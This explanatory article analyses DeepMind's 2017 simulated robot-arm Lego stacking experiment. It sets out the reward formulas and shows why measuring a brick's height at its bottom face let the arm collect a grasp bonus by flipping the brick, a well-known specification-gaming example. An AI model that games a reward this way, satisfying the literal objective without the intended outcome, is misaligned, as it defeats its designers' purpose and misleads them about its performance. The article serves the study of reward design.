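# The block-flipping case in simulated robotic Lego stacking

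## The stacking task and how the arm was trained

In April 2017 a team at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, published a study in which a simulated robot arm learned to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. In one failed version of the training, the arm turned the brick upside down instead. The team meant to reward the arm for grasping the brick, but their formula inferred a grasp from the brick's height and measured that height at the wrong point on the brick, so the arm received the reward for lifting the brick when it had only turned it over. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) mentions the failure in half a sentence. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later used it as the opening example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal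 objective without achieving the intended outcome.

### The arm, the bricks and the simulator

The robot was a Jaco, a Kinova arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Popov and colleagues ran the stacking experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates, in small time steps, how solid bodies move, collide and slide over one another. They matched the simulated arm closely to a real Jaco in their laboratory. Two Duplo bricks lay on the simulated table, and the arm had to pick up the red one (brick 1) and place it on the blue one (brick 2). Both bricks moved freely, so the fingers could accidentally knock either of them away.

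At each 50-millisecond step, the control program receives a list of measurements and outputs nine target speeds, one for each of the six arm joints and three fingers. An episode ends after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simulator then puts the arm in a new random configuration and starts the next episode.

The measurements are the angle and angular velocity of each joint and finger, the *pose* (position and orientation) of each brick, and the distances from the bricks to the pinch position, which is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed. The setup has no camera. A program could in principle work out these distances from the other measurements, but training needed two to three times as many steps when the team left out the vector between gripper and brick.

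The simulator supplies all these numbers exactly. On a real table, someone would have to install equipment to track the bricks, as Popov and colleagues acknowledge. Because the numbers include orientation, the control program received different inputs for an upside-down brick and an upright one. The failure is therefore unlikely to have been caused by missing information about which way up the brick lay.

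### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning trains a control program of this kind by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and the rule by which it turns measurements into joint speeds is its *policy*. Here the policy is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights. After each step the simulation computes one number, the *reward*, from a formula that the researchers wrote. The sum of the rewards over one episode is the *return*:

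$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{150}$$

Training searches for a policy with a high average return over the random starting positions. The researchers specify what they want from the arm only through the formula for $r$. They don't separately tell the agent what a stack is or that it should build one.

The learning algorithm discounts future rewards. It multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Popov and colleagues state their goal in this discounted form but plot the return of each episode to show how well the arm does. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the field's basic concepts, describes a similar mixture as common practice, with the plain sum as the target and the discount used only to estimate values.

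The simplest reward for stacking is 1 at every step in which brick 1 sits on brick 2, and 0 at every other step. This is a *sparse reward*, one given only for the completed task. If the arm has the brick in place by step 50 and leaves it there, its return is about 100. An arm that carries the brick across the table but drops it just short gets a return of 0, the same as an arm that never moves.

Popov and colleagues set three tasks with rewards of this kind:

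| Task | Start of the episode | The reward is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Both bricks on the table | Brick 1 is more than 3 cm above the table |
| StackInHand | Brick 1 already in the gripper | Brick 1 sits on brick 2 |
| Stack | Both bricks on the table | Brick 1 sits on brick 2 |

Grasp and StackInHand are roughly the two halves of Stack. The sparse reward is enough to train the arm on either half, because an untrained arm moving more or less at random occasionally lifts a brick or, if it starts with brick 1 in the gripper, sets it down in the right place. The algorithm can learn from those episodes. In the full task, the arm would have to reach, close its fingers, lift, carry, align and lower by accident within 7.5 seconds. That almost never happens, so the reward stays at 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. When the team tried the sparse reward on the full task, the arm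 did not learn.

Other groups had the same problem. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) observe that finding a reward above zero becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer or the robot has more joints to control. *Learning by Playing* (2018) reports a test of the standard version of the algorithm that Popov and colleagues built on, using a simulated Jaco arm, a closely related stacking task and a sparse reward. The algorithm's reward stayed at zero, even with 36 copies of the simulation gathering experience at once.

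A common remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for progress towards the goal. For Stack, the team added smaller rewards for bringing the gripper to brick 1 and for grasping it, and in the most detailed version for moving brick 1 towards its place on brick 2. The problem was in the reward for grasping, the *grasp bonus*, a fixed amount given at every step in which the formula counted brick 1 as lifted. In a reply to readers of *Specification gaming*, Krakovna explained that in the failed version the arm received this bonus whenever the brick's *bottom face*, the open side without studs, was more than 3 cm up.

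Popov and colleagues warn that shaping typically changes which behaviour is optimal, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely. Nair and colleagues also caution that a reward shaped by hand can lead to worse performance, and they supplied demonstrations of the task instead. In the full task, Popov's team found that the arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a stack, but every reward it could learn from also rewarded things other than a stack.

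### How the algorithm turns reward into behaviour

The learning algorithm was an extended form of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at the same laboratory had introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DDPG was one of the first deep reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous actions, and researchers still work on it. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025), for example, proposes a change to how it reuses old experience.

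DeepMind's earlier Deep Q Network played Atari games by estimating the value of each available move and taking the best one. This method is hard to apply to a robot arm because the arm's actions are continuous. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that even three settings per joint would give a seven-joint arm 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at each step. With three settings for each of its nine speeds, the Jaco would have 19,683, and its control would still be very coarse for fitting one brick onto another.

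DDPG gets round this with two networks. The *actor* is the policy: measurements go in, nine joint speeds come out. The *critic* takes the measurements together with a set of joint speeds and estimates the discounted return from that moment on. While the arm moves, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's output, so that the arm also makes motions the current policy would not have produced. It stores each step in a *replay buffer* as a record of four things: the measurements $s$, the speeds $a$, the reward $r$ and the next measurements $s'$. Then it draws a random batch of records from the buffer and makes two corrections. First it moves the critic's estimate for each record closer to

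$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$$

where $\mu(s')$ stands for the speeds the actor would choose in the next situation and $Q$ for the critic's estimate of what follows from them. So the target is the reward that the arm really received plus a discounted guess about the rest. After that the algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if each of the nine speeds were a little higher or lower, and adjusts the actor's weights to push its output in the direction of the higher estimate. Since the target depends on the same networks that are changing, the procedure can easily become unstable. Lillicrap and colleagues compute the target with separate copies of both networks that follow the originals slowly, and they found that learning without these copies went very poorly in many of their simulated tasks.

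Suppose the noise makes a finger catch brick 1 so that the reward jumps from 0 to some positive number. The critic's estimate for that situation and those joint speeds goes up. In later batches the estimate for the step before also goes up, because its target includes the value of the situation that followed, and the higher estimates gradually spread back towards the start of the episode. The actor shifts towards the motions that lead to the reward, so the arm makes them more often and more records of the same kind enter the buffer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the original DDPG experiments, a reward 100 steps ahead still counts for about 37 per cent of its full amount, so a reward late in an episode can influence how the arm first approaches the brick.

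None of these calculations depends on why the reward went up. If the formula rewards a brick lying on its studs, the critic's estimates rise and the actor shifts toward the actions the critic rates higher, just as they would for a brick held securely between the fingers.

The first of two changes Popov and colleagues made to DDPG was to let it update its networks more than once per simulation step. They tried up to 40 updates per step. After a million steps, the version with one update per step had made no visible progress on StackInHand, and only a few of its controllers had learned to grasp. With 40 updates, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps on StackInHand and 300,000 on Grasp, or roughly 1,300 and 2,000 episodes respectively. They suggest the effect was so large because, with a single update, the networks never properly fit the data already in the buffer,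 and the poorly fitted policy then collects poorer data as it moves the arm. Raising the learning rate instead tended to make training unstable.

Forty updates per step take a lot of computing, so the second change divides the work among sixteen workers. They run at once, each with its own simulated arm and its own copy of the networks. Each worker calculates corrections from its own copy and applies them to one shared set of weights without waiting for the others. The team estimates that this made training about 16 times faster on StackInHand and about 8 times faster on Grasp, though the estimate leaves out the time the computers spend communicating.

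Both changes affect how much the algorithm learns from its experience, but neither changes the reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that getting the reward right matters more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weak one would have missed.

### Training with a real robot in mind

A simulator can run day and night on many machines, but the team still cared a great deal about the number of steps because of the Jaco arm in the laboratory. Popov and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the same kind of learning would be feasible on real hardware. Simulated experiments of the time could use hundreds of millions of control steps. At 50 milliseconds each, a hundred million steps would keep one real arm moving for 58 days without a pause, not counting the time someone needs to put the bricks back after every attempt.

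Once the shaping rewards worked, the arm learned the full task in fewer than 10 million steps, or less than 10 hours of movement spread over 16 robots. The team took this as a sign that training on real arms might soon be practical, and their initial experiments on the physical robot had shown a generally good match with the simulation. The stacking result itself, though, came from simulation and relied on brick poses that a real robot would have needed some way to obtain.

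In 2017, picking up one loose object and placing it precisely on another was at the limit of what anyone could train, even in simulation. The closest precedent that Popov and colleagues describe is a door-opening task, which two real robots learned in about two hours, but with a passive hook in place of a hand and with the arm and door in the same starting position every time. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) reports that learning methods of this type, which work without a model of the physics, had so far achieved only fairly simple manipulation behaviours, using hands of two or three fingers or the whole arm.

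The work soon moved to real arms, which at first learned only parts of the task. In February 2018 *Learning by Playing* described a real Jaco that learned to lift a block in about 10 hours. Its developers had to reduce the controls from nine joint speeds to four numbers, because learning with the full set would have taken several days of non-stop practice. A month later *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) reported that a Sawyer, a different make of arm, had learned in under two hours to press a Lego block onto another one. That arm held its block from the start, so it never had to grasp anything, and its reward included a term for pushing downwards. By the end of 2023, *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had described real Sawyer arms that learned to stack objects of many shapes.

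## How the reward was computed from positions

At every 50-millisecond step, the stacking reward function takes a few positions from the simulator, applies three yes/no tests to them and returns a number between 0 and 1. Popov and colleagues give the formulas in an appendix. Their reward is *pose-based*, meaning it is calculated from the positions or orientations of the objects and the gripper. The number for each step depends only on where things are at that step, so the arm loses the grasp bonus as soon as brick 1 no longer counts as lifted.

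### The four inputs

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $b_z^{(1)}$ | The height of brick 1 above the table |
| $s^{B1}$ | A point roughly at the centre of brick 1 |
| $s^{B2}$ | A point just above brick 2, where $s^{B1}$ will be when brick 1 sits on brick 2 |
| $s^P$ | The pinch position, roughly where the fingertips would meet |

The height is a single number. The other three inputs are points with x, y and z coordinates, which are called *sites* in MuJoCo. According to the *Overview* chapter of DeepMind's MuJoCo documentation, sites mark locations of interest on a body and take no part in collisions. The site above brick 2 can therefore be in empty space, and brick 1 and the fingers pass through it.

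A site moves and turns with its body. At each time step MuJoCo works out the position $x$ and the orientation $R$ (a rotation matrix) of every body in the coordinates of the simulated room. A site at a fixed offset $o$ from the body's origin then lies at

$$p = x + R\,o$$

The offset is fixed relative to the brick, and $R$ rotates it with the brick. Unless the site is at the brick's origin, turning the brick can change the site's height even if the origin doesn't move.

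The appendix describes $b_z^{(1)}$ only as the height of brick 1 above the table. Neither this description nor the formula shows the *reference point*, the point on the brick from which the team measured the height. The choice hardly matters if the brick stays upright. A Duplo brick is about 1.9 cm tall without its studs, so its centre is always about 1 cm above its bottom face, and moving the threshold by 1 cm makes up for switching between the two points. If the brick can turn over, the height difference between those points changes, so no fixed correction works. With the wrong reference point, the arm received the grasp bonus for flipping the brick.

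The team put the site above brick 2 at the point where the centre of brick 1 ends up in a finished stack, so the stack test only has to check whether the centre of brick 1 is close to the site. The sizes of the bricks don't appear in the formula.

### The three tests

The test for *reach* is true when the pinch position is inside an imaginary box around brick 1:

$$|s^{B1}_x - s^P_x| < \Delta^{\text{reach}}_x, \quad |s^{B1}_y - s^P_y| < \Delta^{\text{reach}}_y, \quad |s^{B1}_z - s^P_z| < \Delta^{\text{reach}}_z$$

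Each $\Delta$ is half the length of one side of the box. With half-lengths of 3 cm, for example, the pinch position would have to be inside a 6 cm cube centred on brick 1. The fingers can be open or closed, and they don't have to touch anything.

The test for *grasp* is a single comparison:

$$b_z^{(1)} > \theta$$

The appendix leaves the threshold $\theta$ as a symbol, but the main text sets it at 3 cm. The same test decided the reward in the separate Grasp task. By definition, the grasp test uses only the brick's height and does not compare the brick with the gripper, although Popov and colleagues write all four inputs after the name of each test in the formulas for the complete reward.

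The test for *stack* is another box, this time around the site above brick 2:

$$d = C^{(2)}\,(s^{B1} - s^{B2}), \qquad |d_x| < \Delta^{\text{stack}}_x, \quad |d_y| < \Delta^{\text{stack}}_y, \quad |d_z| < \Delta^{\text{stack}}_z$$

The difference $s^{B1} - s^{B2}$ is the displacement between the actual and intended positions of brick 1's centre. The matrix $C^{(2)}$ converts this displacement from the room's axes to the axes of brick 2, so $d_x$ and $d_y$ are measured along the sides of brick 2 and $d_z$ in the direction of its studs.

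The conversion is necessary because brick 2 lies loose on the table and the fingers can turn it. Suppose the box allows an error of 1 cm along x and 0.5 cm along y, and brick 1 sits 0.8 cm too far along x, so the test is true. If the whole stack turns 90 degrees on the table, the bricks fit together as before, but in the room's coordinates the 0.8 cm error now points along y, where the limit is 0.5 cm, and a test without $C^{(2)}$ would be false. With $C^{(2)}$, the error remains 0.8 cm along brick 2's own x axis, so the test stays true. The conversion also matters when brick 2 has tipped onto its side, because "on top of it" then no longer means "above it" in the room.

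The reach test doesn't use such a matrix, so its box stays parallel to the walls of the room however brick 1 is turned. This seems harmless, since the test only has to check whether the gripper is near the brick.

The stack test also doesn't require the fingers to let go, so it is true even if the arm is still holding brick 1 in the right place. Popov and colleagues call the criterion quite complicated to express in terms of sites, and suggest that on real hardware a contact sensor attached to brick 2 could serve the same purpose.

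### The two smooth terms

A yes/no test gives the same answer for a gripper 10 cm from the brick as for one 40 cm away, so its result contains no hint about which way to move. For the most detailed version of the reward the team therefore added two terms that change gradually with distance:

$$r_{S1} = 1 - \tanh^2\!\big(w_1 \lVert s^{B1} - s^P \rVert\big)$$

$$r_{S2} = 1 - \tanh^2\!\big(w_2 \lVert s^{B1} - s^{B2} \rVert\big)$$

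The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The term $r_{S1}$ grows as the gripper approaches brick 1, and $r_{S2}$ grows as brick 1 approaches its place on brick 2. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each term equals 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 far away. Subtracting the distance itself would be simpler but would have no lower limit. Because $r_{S1}$ and $r_{S2}$ always lie between 0 and 1, the team could multiply each by a constant and know the most reward it could add.

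The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how quickly the terms fall off, and Popov and colleagues don't publish them. Later work suggests what they might have been. *Learning by Playing* gives a reward for the real Jaco arm that contains the same curve with a number filled in, $1 - \tanh^2(d/10)$, where the distances are evidently in centimetres. That corresponds to a weight of 0.1 per centimetre. *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2018), which describes another DeepMind algorithm built on DDPG, uses the curve for a simulated hand that handles a cylinder. There the designers choose a margin, and the weight follows from the rule that the term should be down to 0.05 at that distance:

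$$w = \frac{\tanh^{-1}\!\sqrt{0.95}}{\text{margin}}$$

For the 5 cm margin in the task of catching the cylinder, this comes to about 0.44 per centimetre. The two weights give very different rewards:

| Distance | Term with $w$ = 0.1 per cm | Term with $w$ = 0.44 per cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 5 cm | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 10 cm | 0.42 | 0.0007 |
| 20 cm | 0.07 | practically 0 |

With the smaller weight, the reward already rises slightly when a gripper 20 cm from the brick moves a little closer. With the larger weight, the curve is so flat at that distance that the term makes no noticeable difference until the arm comes within several centimetres of the brick by accident. Both weights are compatible with the published formula.

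Popov and colleagues expect the smooth reward terms to tolerate some imprecision. They write that on a real robot, a camera system that only roughly locates the center of each object would be enough.

### Four rewards from the same parts

The team calls its staged rewards *composite rewards*, because they increase as the arm completes the parts of the task. Together with the sparse reward, there are four versions. The first column that applies determines the reward for the step:

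| Reward | Stack is true | Grasp is true, stack is not | Only reach is true | No test is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasp shaping | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach and grasp shaping | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Full composite shaping | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.125 |

The amounts don't add up across the columns. An arm that holds brick 1 in its place on brick 2 has also reached it, but it receives 1 for that step, not 1.125. Written out, the full composite reward is

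$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if stack} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,r_{S2} & \text{if grasp but not stack} \\ 0.125 & \text{if reach but neither grasp nor stack} \\ 0.125\,r_{S1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Within a single step, a later stage always earns a higher reward than an earlier one. While the brick is on the table, moving the gripper closer to it can raise the reward to at most 0.125. Once the grasp test is true, the reward is at least 0.25. Carrying the brick towards its destination can raise it to almost 0.5, and completing the stack doubles that.

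The paper's printed formula differs from this one in the line for a grasped brick, where it has $r_{S2}(s^{B1}, s^P)$, with the pinch position where the site above brick 2 should be. Taken literally, this term would measure how close brick 1 is to the fingers holding it. The reward would rise to nearly 0.5 as soon as the arm had lifted the brick and stay there wherever the arm carried it, so it would not encourage moving brick 1 towards brick 2.

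This is almost certainly a misprint. A few lines earlier, the appendix defines $r_{S2}$ with the site above brick 2, and the paper's list of reward components describes it as the distance from the first brick to the stacking site of the second. The training results also support this reading, since without specially chosen starting positions the arm learned the full task only with the full composite reward. A reimplementation should use the definition rather than the printed line.

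### One episode from start to finish

The table below shows the reward the arm receives at each stage, calculated with assumed values apart from the 3 cm threshold and the fixed amounts. Both weights are set to 0.1 per centimetre, as in *Learning by Playing*. The reach box has half-lengths of 3 cm and the stack box 0.5 cm in every direction. Both simulated bricks are assumed to be as tall as real Duplo bricks and to stay upright throughout, and the height of brick 1 is taken to be that of its bottom face.

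| What the arm has done | Tests that are true | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; the gripper is 20 cm from brick 1 | None | 0.125 × 0.07 = 0.009 |
| Moved the gripper to 10 cm from brick 1 | None | 0.125 × 0.42 = 0.052 |
| Moved the gripper to 5 cm from brick 1 | None | 0.125 × 0.79 = 0.098 |
| Placed its fingers around brick 1 | Reach | 0.125 |
| Closed its fingers and lifted brick 1 by 2 cm | Reach | 0.125 |
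| Lifted brick 1 just over 3 cm, 15 cm from its place on brick 2 | Reach, grasp | 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.295 |
| Carried it to 5 cm from its place, still above 3 cm | Reach, grasp | 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.447 |
| Brought it to 2 cm directly above its place | Reach, grasp | 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.490 |
| Lowered it to 1 cm above its place | Reach | 0.125 |
| Set it down on brick 2 | Stack | 1 |

The reward rises for most of the episode, but it stays at 0.125 from when the arm places its fingers around the brick until it lifts the brick past 3 cm. An arm firmly holding the brick 2 cm above the table therefore receives the same reward as one whose open fingers only surround it.

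The reward falls just before the stack is complete. The arm gets the grasp bonus only while the bottom face of brick 1 is more than 3 cm above the table, but in a finished stack that face is at about 1.9 cm. With the assumed numbers, an arm lowering the brick into place therefore loses the bonus 1.1 cm above the final position. The stack test becomes true only within the last 0.5 cm, and in between the reward is 0.125. A stack box with a half-height of more than 1.1 cm would close this gap. Measuring the height at the centre of the brick would also close it, because the centre drops below 3 cm only about a millimetre before the end, when the stack test is already true.

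Popov and colleagues report a similar unexpected failure in their experiments, in which the arm didn't stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. They don't give the dimensions of that version either, so we can't tell whether the gap was as wide as the one in the table.

Most of the return of a successful episode still comes from the finished stack. If brick 1 is in place from step 61 onwards, the remaining 90 steps add 90 to the return, while the first 60 add at most 30, even at the highest reward available before the stack. Under the sparse reward, the same episode would have a return of exactly 90. The shaping rewards add comparatively little to the return of an arm that can already stack, but they matter for an arm that can't yet stack because they are its whole return.

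### Height as evidence of a grasp

No part of the reward checks whether the fingers are holding anything. In its list of reward components, the paper justifies the grasp test by stating that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The idea is reasonable, because the scene contains only a table, two bricks and an arm. If brick 1 were resting upright on the other brick, its bottom face would be lower than 3 cm, so at that height only the arm could be supporting it.

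The argument depends on three conditions, and if any of them fails, the grasp test can be true without a grasp. The brick must be at rest or moving slowly, because a brick that a finger has flicked into the air would count as grasped while it was above the threshold. The arm must be gripping the brick and not, for example, balancing it on the back of its fingers. Most importantly, the measured height must be the distance from the table to whichever side of the brick faces down.

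The team could have checked for contact directly. DeepMind notes that MuJoCo can simulate touch sensors, and the simulated Jaco in *Learning by Playing* had one on each of its three fingers. A good test would probably have needed both height and contact, because a finger that pushes the brick across the table also touches it. *Learning by Playing* relied on height again for lifting with the real arm, which had no touch sensors. But that reward used whichever point of the block was lowest at the time, and it reached its full value only above 7.5 cm.

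The four rewards also have no term for which way up brick 1 is. The matrix $C^{(2)}$ gives the orientation of brick 2, but no formula contains a corresponding matrix for brick 1, and the stack test doesn't explicitly check brick 1's orientation. If the arm placed brick 1 upside down on brick 2, the studs of the two bricks would collide and the centre of brick 1 would sit a few millimetres too high. Whether that counted as a stack would depend on the height of the stack box, which is also unpublished.

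Other rewards of the period did include orientation. For a task in which the simulated hand picks up a cylinder and brings it to a target pose, *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* uses

$$r = 0.5\,\psi_{\text{pos}}\,(1 + \psi_{\text{ori}})$$

where $\psi_{\text{pos}}$ is a tanh-squared curve for the distance to the target and $\psi_{\text{ori}}$ is one for the angle between the long axis of the cylinder and that of the target. A cylinder in the right place but upside down gives a reward of 0.5, and one that is also the right way up gives 1. Since the distance term multiplies the whole expression, the hand gains almost nothing by turning the cylinder while it is still far from the target. The paper explains that this encourages the hand to pick the object up before trying to orient it.

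The orientation of brick 1 could affect the Lego reward only by changing the position of a point on the brick. For the grasp test, that was the point whose height the team measured.

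## Why a flipped brick counted as grasped

Nearly everything known about the mistake comes from two short statements by DeepMind researchers. One is half a sentence in the 2017 paper, and the other is a 2020 reply to a reader by Victoria Krakovna, the first author of *Specification gaming*. The team never published the code for the faulty reward, so any explanation of why a flipped brick counted as grasped is an inference from these statements and the brick's shape.

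### The half-sentence in the paper

Popov and colleagues mention the flip while advising readers to take great care with reward functions. It is one of three unexpected failures they describe from their own design work. In one of the others, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm failed to stack because it lost the grasp bonus early. The flip happened because the arm received "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". They refer to a video for examples.

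Popov and colleagues therefore attribute the mistake to the reward, not to the simulator or the learning algorithm. They don't say which reference point the faulty version used, what its threshold was, or which of the composite rewards they were testing. They normally trained ten agents for each setting, with different initial network weights, but they don't report how many flipped the brick.

The appendix is not much help here because it describes the team's final reward, and even there it doesn't state the reference point for the height of brick 1.

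### A reader's question about the upside-down brick

Krakovna asked participants in an online AI safety meeting for feedback on *Specification gaming*, and one of them had trouble with the Lego example. The article describes the reward in terms of the height of the red block's "bottom face". The participant at first took this to mean whichever face was lowest at the time, and understood only on a second reading that it meant the hollow side.

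If the arm was rewarded for the height of the hollow side, it should have earned more by putting the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, where that side would have been higher still. The reader wondered whether the arm didn't do this because it was too difficult compared with simply turning the brick over. If so, the flip would be a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a quite different behaviour would earn more.

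Krakovna answered that the reward didn't grow with height. The arm got the same bonus whenever the brick's bottom face was above 3 cm, and flipping the brick was an easy way to collect it. Stacking the brick upside down on the blue one would have earned the same bonus but been harder. She agreed that the article made the reward sound proportional to height and said she would make a note to fix this in a later version. The reader confirmed having assumed a proportional reward and said the explanation made much more sense.

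Her answer fits the half-sentence in the paper. The bottom face is part of the brick and rises when the brick turns over, so it would be a wrong reference point in just the way Popov and colleagues describe. Her answer also fits the structure of the published rewards, which give a fixed grasp bonus above a threshold.

The part of the answer that says the reward for an upside-down brick on top of brick 2 would be "the same" may be slightly too simple. It is true of the two simpler composite rewards, which give 0.25 per step wherever the lifted brick is. Under the full composite reward, the reward for a grasped brick also rises as brick 1 approaches its place on brick 2, so an upside-down brick on top would receive nearly 0.5 per step, or 1 if it passed the stack test. Which case applied depends on the version of the reward that produced the flip, and Krakovna doesn't identify it.

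She is also not one of the 2017 paper's ten authors, although she worked at the same laboratory, and she doesn't say in her reply where she got the details. She may have asked the team. The 3 cm figure is also the paper's threshold for the reward that worked, so she could have taken it from the paper and not from the faulty version.

### How turning the brick raises its bottom face

Let $h$ be the height of the brick without its studs, and let the centre be the middle of this body. The tilt $\varphi$ is the angle between the direction in which the studs point and straight up, so it is 0° for an upright brick and 180° for one that is upside down. The middle of the bottom face is then at the height

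$$z_{\text{bottom}} = z_{\text{centre}} - \frac{h}{2}\cos\varphi$$

The position of a site is $p = x + R\,o$, where $x$ is the position of the brick's centre, $R$ is the brick's rotation matrix, and $o = (0, 0, -h/2)$ is the site's offset from the centre. The site's height is the vertical component of $p$, and $R$ affects this height through only one entry, which equals $\cos\varphi$.

When the brick is upright, the cosine is 1 and the bottom face is half a brick's height below the centre. At a tilt of 90°, the cosine is 0 and both points are equally high. When the brick is upside down, the cosine is −1 and the bottom face is half a brick's height above the centre. Turning the brick over without moving its centre therefore adds $h$ to the measured height.

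On the table, the centre also rises a little, because an upside-down brick rests on its studs. If the studs are $s$ tall, the flip raises the centre from $h/2$ to $h/2 + s$ and the bottom face from 0 to $h + s$. The measured height therefore increases by more than the height of a brick, even though the arm has lifted it by no more than the height of a stud.

When the brick tilts, one edge of its bottom face is higher than the opposite edge, and Krakovna doesn't specify where on the face the height was measured. The location makes no difference when the brick is exactly upright or upside down, because the whole face is then at the same height.

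### Three reference points on a real brick

To use these formulas we need the size of the brick, which the 2017 paper doesn't give. LEGO describes Duplo bricks as twice the size of regular bricks, and Brick Architect's parts guide, *DUPLO (86 parts)*, confirms that this is true of all three dimensions. According to the unofficial size calculator at Brick Dimensions, a regular brick with two rows of four studs is 15.8 mm wide, 31.8 mm long and 9.6 mm tall without its studs. A Duplo brick of the same type should therefore be about 3.2 cm wide, 6.4 cm long and 1.92 cm tall.

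DeepMind later used the same height in dm_control, its published collection of simulated robots and tasks, which includes a Duplo brick with two rows of four studs. In the copy of the code that Hugging Face hosts, a function stacks one brick 0.0192 metres (1.92 cm) above another. The developers also adjusted the width of the studs until two bricks separated at roughly the same forces as real Duplo bricks, between 6 and 18 newtons. However, the brick code has a 2019 copyright notice, and there is no evidence that the team had used the same model two years earlier.

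The height of the studs is less certain. Brick Dimensions' *How big is a LEGO® stud?* gives 1.8 mm for a regular brick, which doubles to 3.6 mm. Doubling works for the width, since a regular stud is 4.8 mm across and the studs in DeepMind's model are between 9.2 and 9.9 mm.

With these dimensions, a brick lying or standing on the table without any help from the arm has the following heights, in centimetres:

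| Resting pose | Tilt | Middle of the bottom face | Centre | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0° | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Upside down | 180° | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| On its long side | 90° | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| On its end | 90° | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

Popov and colleagues claim that a brick 3 cm up must be in the arm's grip. Of the three reference points, only the brick's lowest point supports this claim. It stays at zero in every resting pose on the table, so it can't rise until the brick leaves the table. The middle of the bottom face can be at any of four heights while the brick rests on the table, depending on its pose.

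Measuring height at the brick's centre guards against a flip much better than measuring at the bottom face, because a flip raises the centre by only 0.36 cm. But a brick standing on its end has its centre at 3.2 cm, just above the threshold, even with no fingers near it. If the simulated bricks had two rows of four studs and the dimensions of real ones, measuring at the centre would have left a smaller version of the same problem.

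We can also ask which thresholds would let a flipped brick through. The threshold $\theta$ has to be high enough that an upright brick on the table doesn't earn the bonus, and the flip pays if the measured height then rises past it:

| Reference point | Thresholds at which a flip earns the bonus |
|---|---|
| Bottom face | $0 < \theta < h + s$, or 0 to 2.3 cm |
| Centre | $h/2 < \theta < h/2 + s$, or 1.0 to 1.3 cm |
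| Lowest point | None |

Because height was measured at the brick's bottom face, flipping the brick would earn the reward at any threshold up to 2.3 cm, including a sensible-looking one such as 2 cm. If height had been measured at the centre, flipping would have earned the reward only if the designer had happened to choose a low threshold.

Measuring height at brick 1's lowest point also works when brick 1 lies flat on an upright brick 2. Whichever way up brick 1 is, that point is between 1.9 and 2.3 cm above the table, below the 3 cm needed to count as grasped. But if brick 2 has fallen onto its side or end, its top is at least 3.2 cm up, so brick 1 could rest there untouched and count as grasped. The arm would have had to lift it there first.

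Neither Popov and colleagues nor Krakovna explains why height was measured at the bottom face, but it is an easy choice to make. The brick's lowest point is on the bottom face when the brick is upright and on top of a stud when it is upside down, so no single MuJoCo site can follow it. A marker on the underside gives the right answer as long as the brick stays upright, and it reads exactly zero when the brick lies normally on the table, as one would expect of a "height above the table". A designer who pictured the arm picking up an upright brick could easily have overlooked the other poses.

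### The reported threshold is too high for a real brick

Taken literally, Krakovna's rule would not have rewarded flipping a brick with real Duplo dimensions, which is a problem for the explanation so far. The rule gives the bonus when the bottom face is more than 3 cm up, but the bottom face of an upside-down Duplo brick on the table is only about 2.3 cm up.

The 0.7 cm difference is too large to come from rounding or from the uncertain height of the studs. The studs would have to be 1.08 cm tall, three times the doubled figure, to lift the bottom face of an upside-down brick to 3 cm. Choosing another point on the bottom face doesn't explain the difference either, because all points on that face are equally high in this pose.

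The bottom face can be higher *during* the flip than after it. Up to a tilt of 90°, the brick pivots on one edge of its bottom face, and the middle of that face is at a height of $(a/2)\sin\varphi$. Here $a$ is the width of the brick if it rolls sideways over its long edge, and its length if it turns end over end. Beyond 90° the brick pivots on an edge of its top or on its studs, which raises the bottom face further before it comes down again. The table gives the height of the middle of the bottom face in centimetres, with some part of the brick always touching the table:

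| Tilt | Rolling sideways | Turning end over end |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 90° | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 135° | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 150° | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 180° | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A brick that rolls sideways never rises above 3 cm. One that turns end over end is above 3 cm at tilts between about 71° and 164°, so the arm would receive the bonus for part of the movement and lose it as the brick settled onto its studs.

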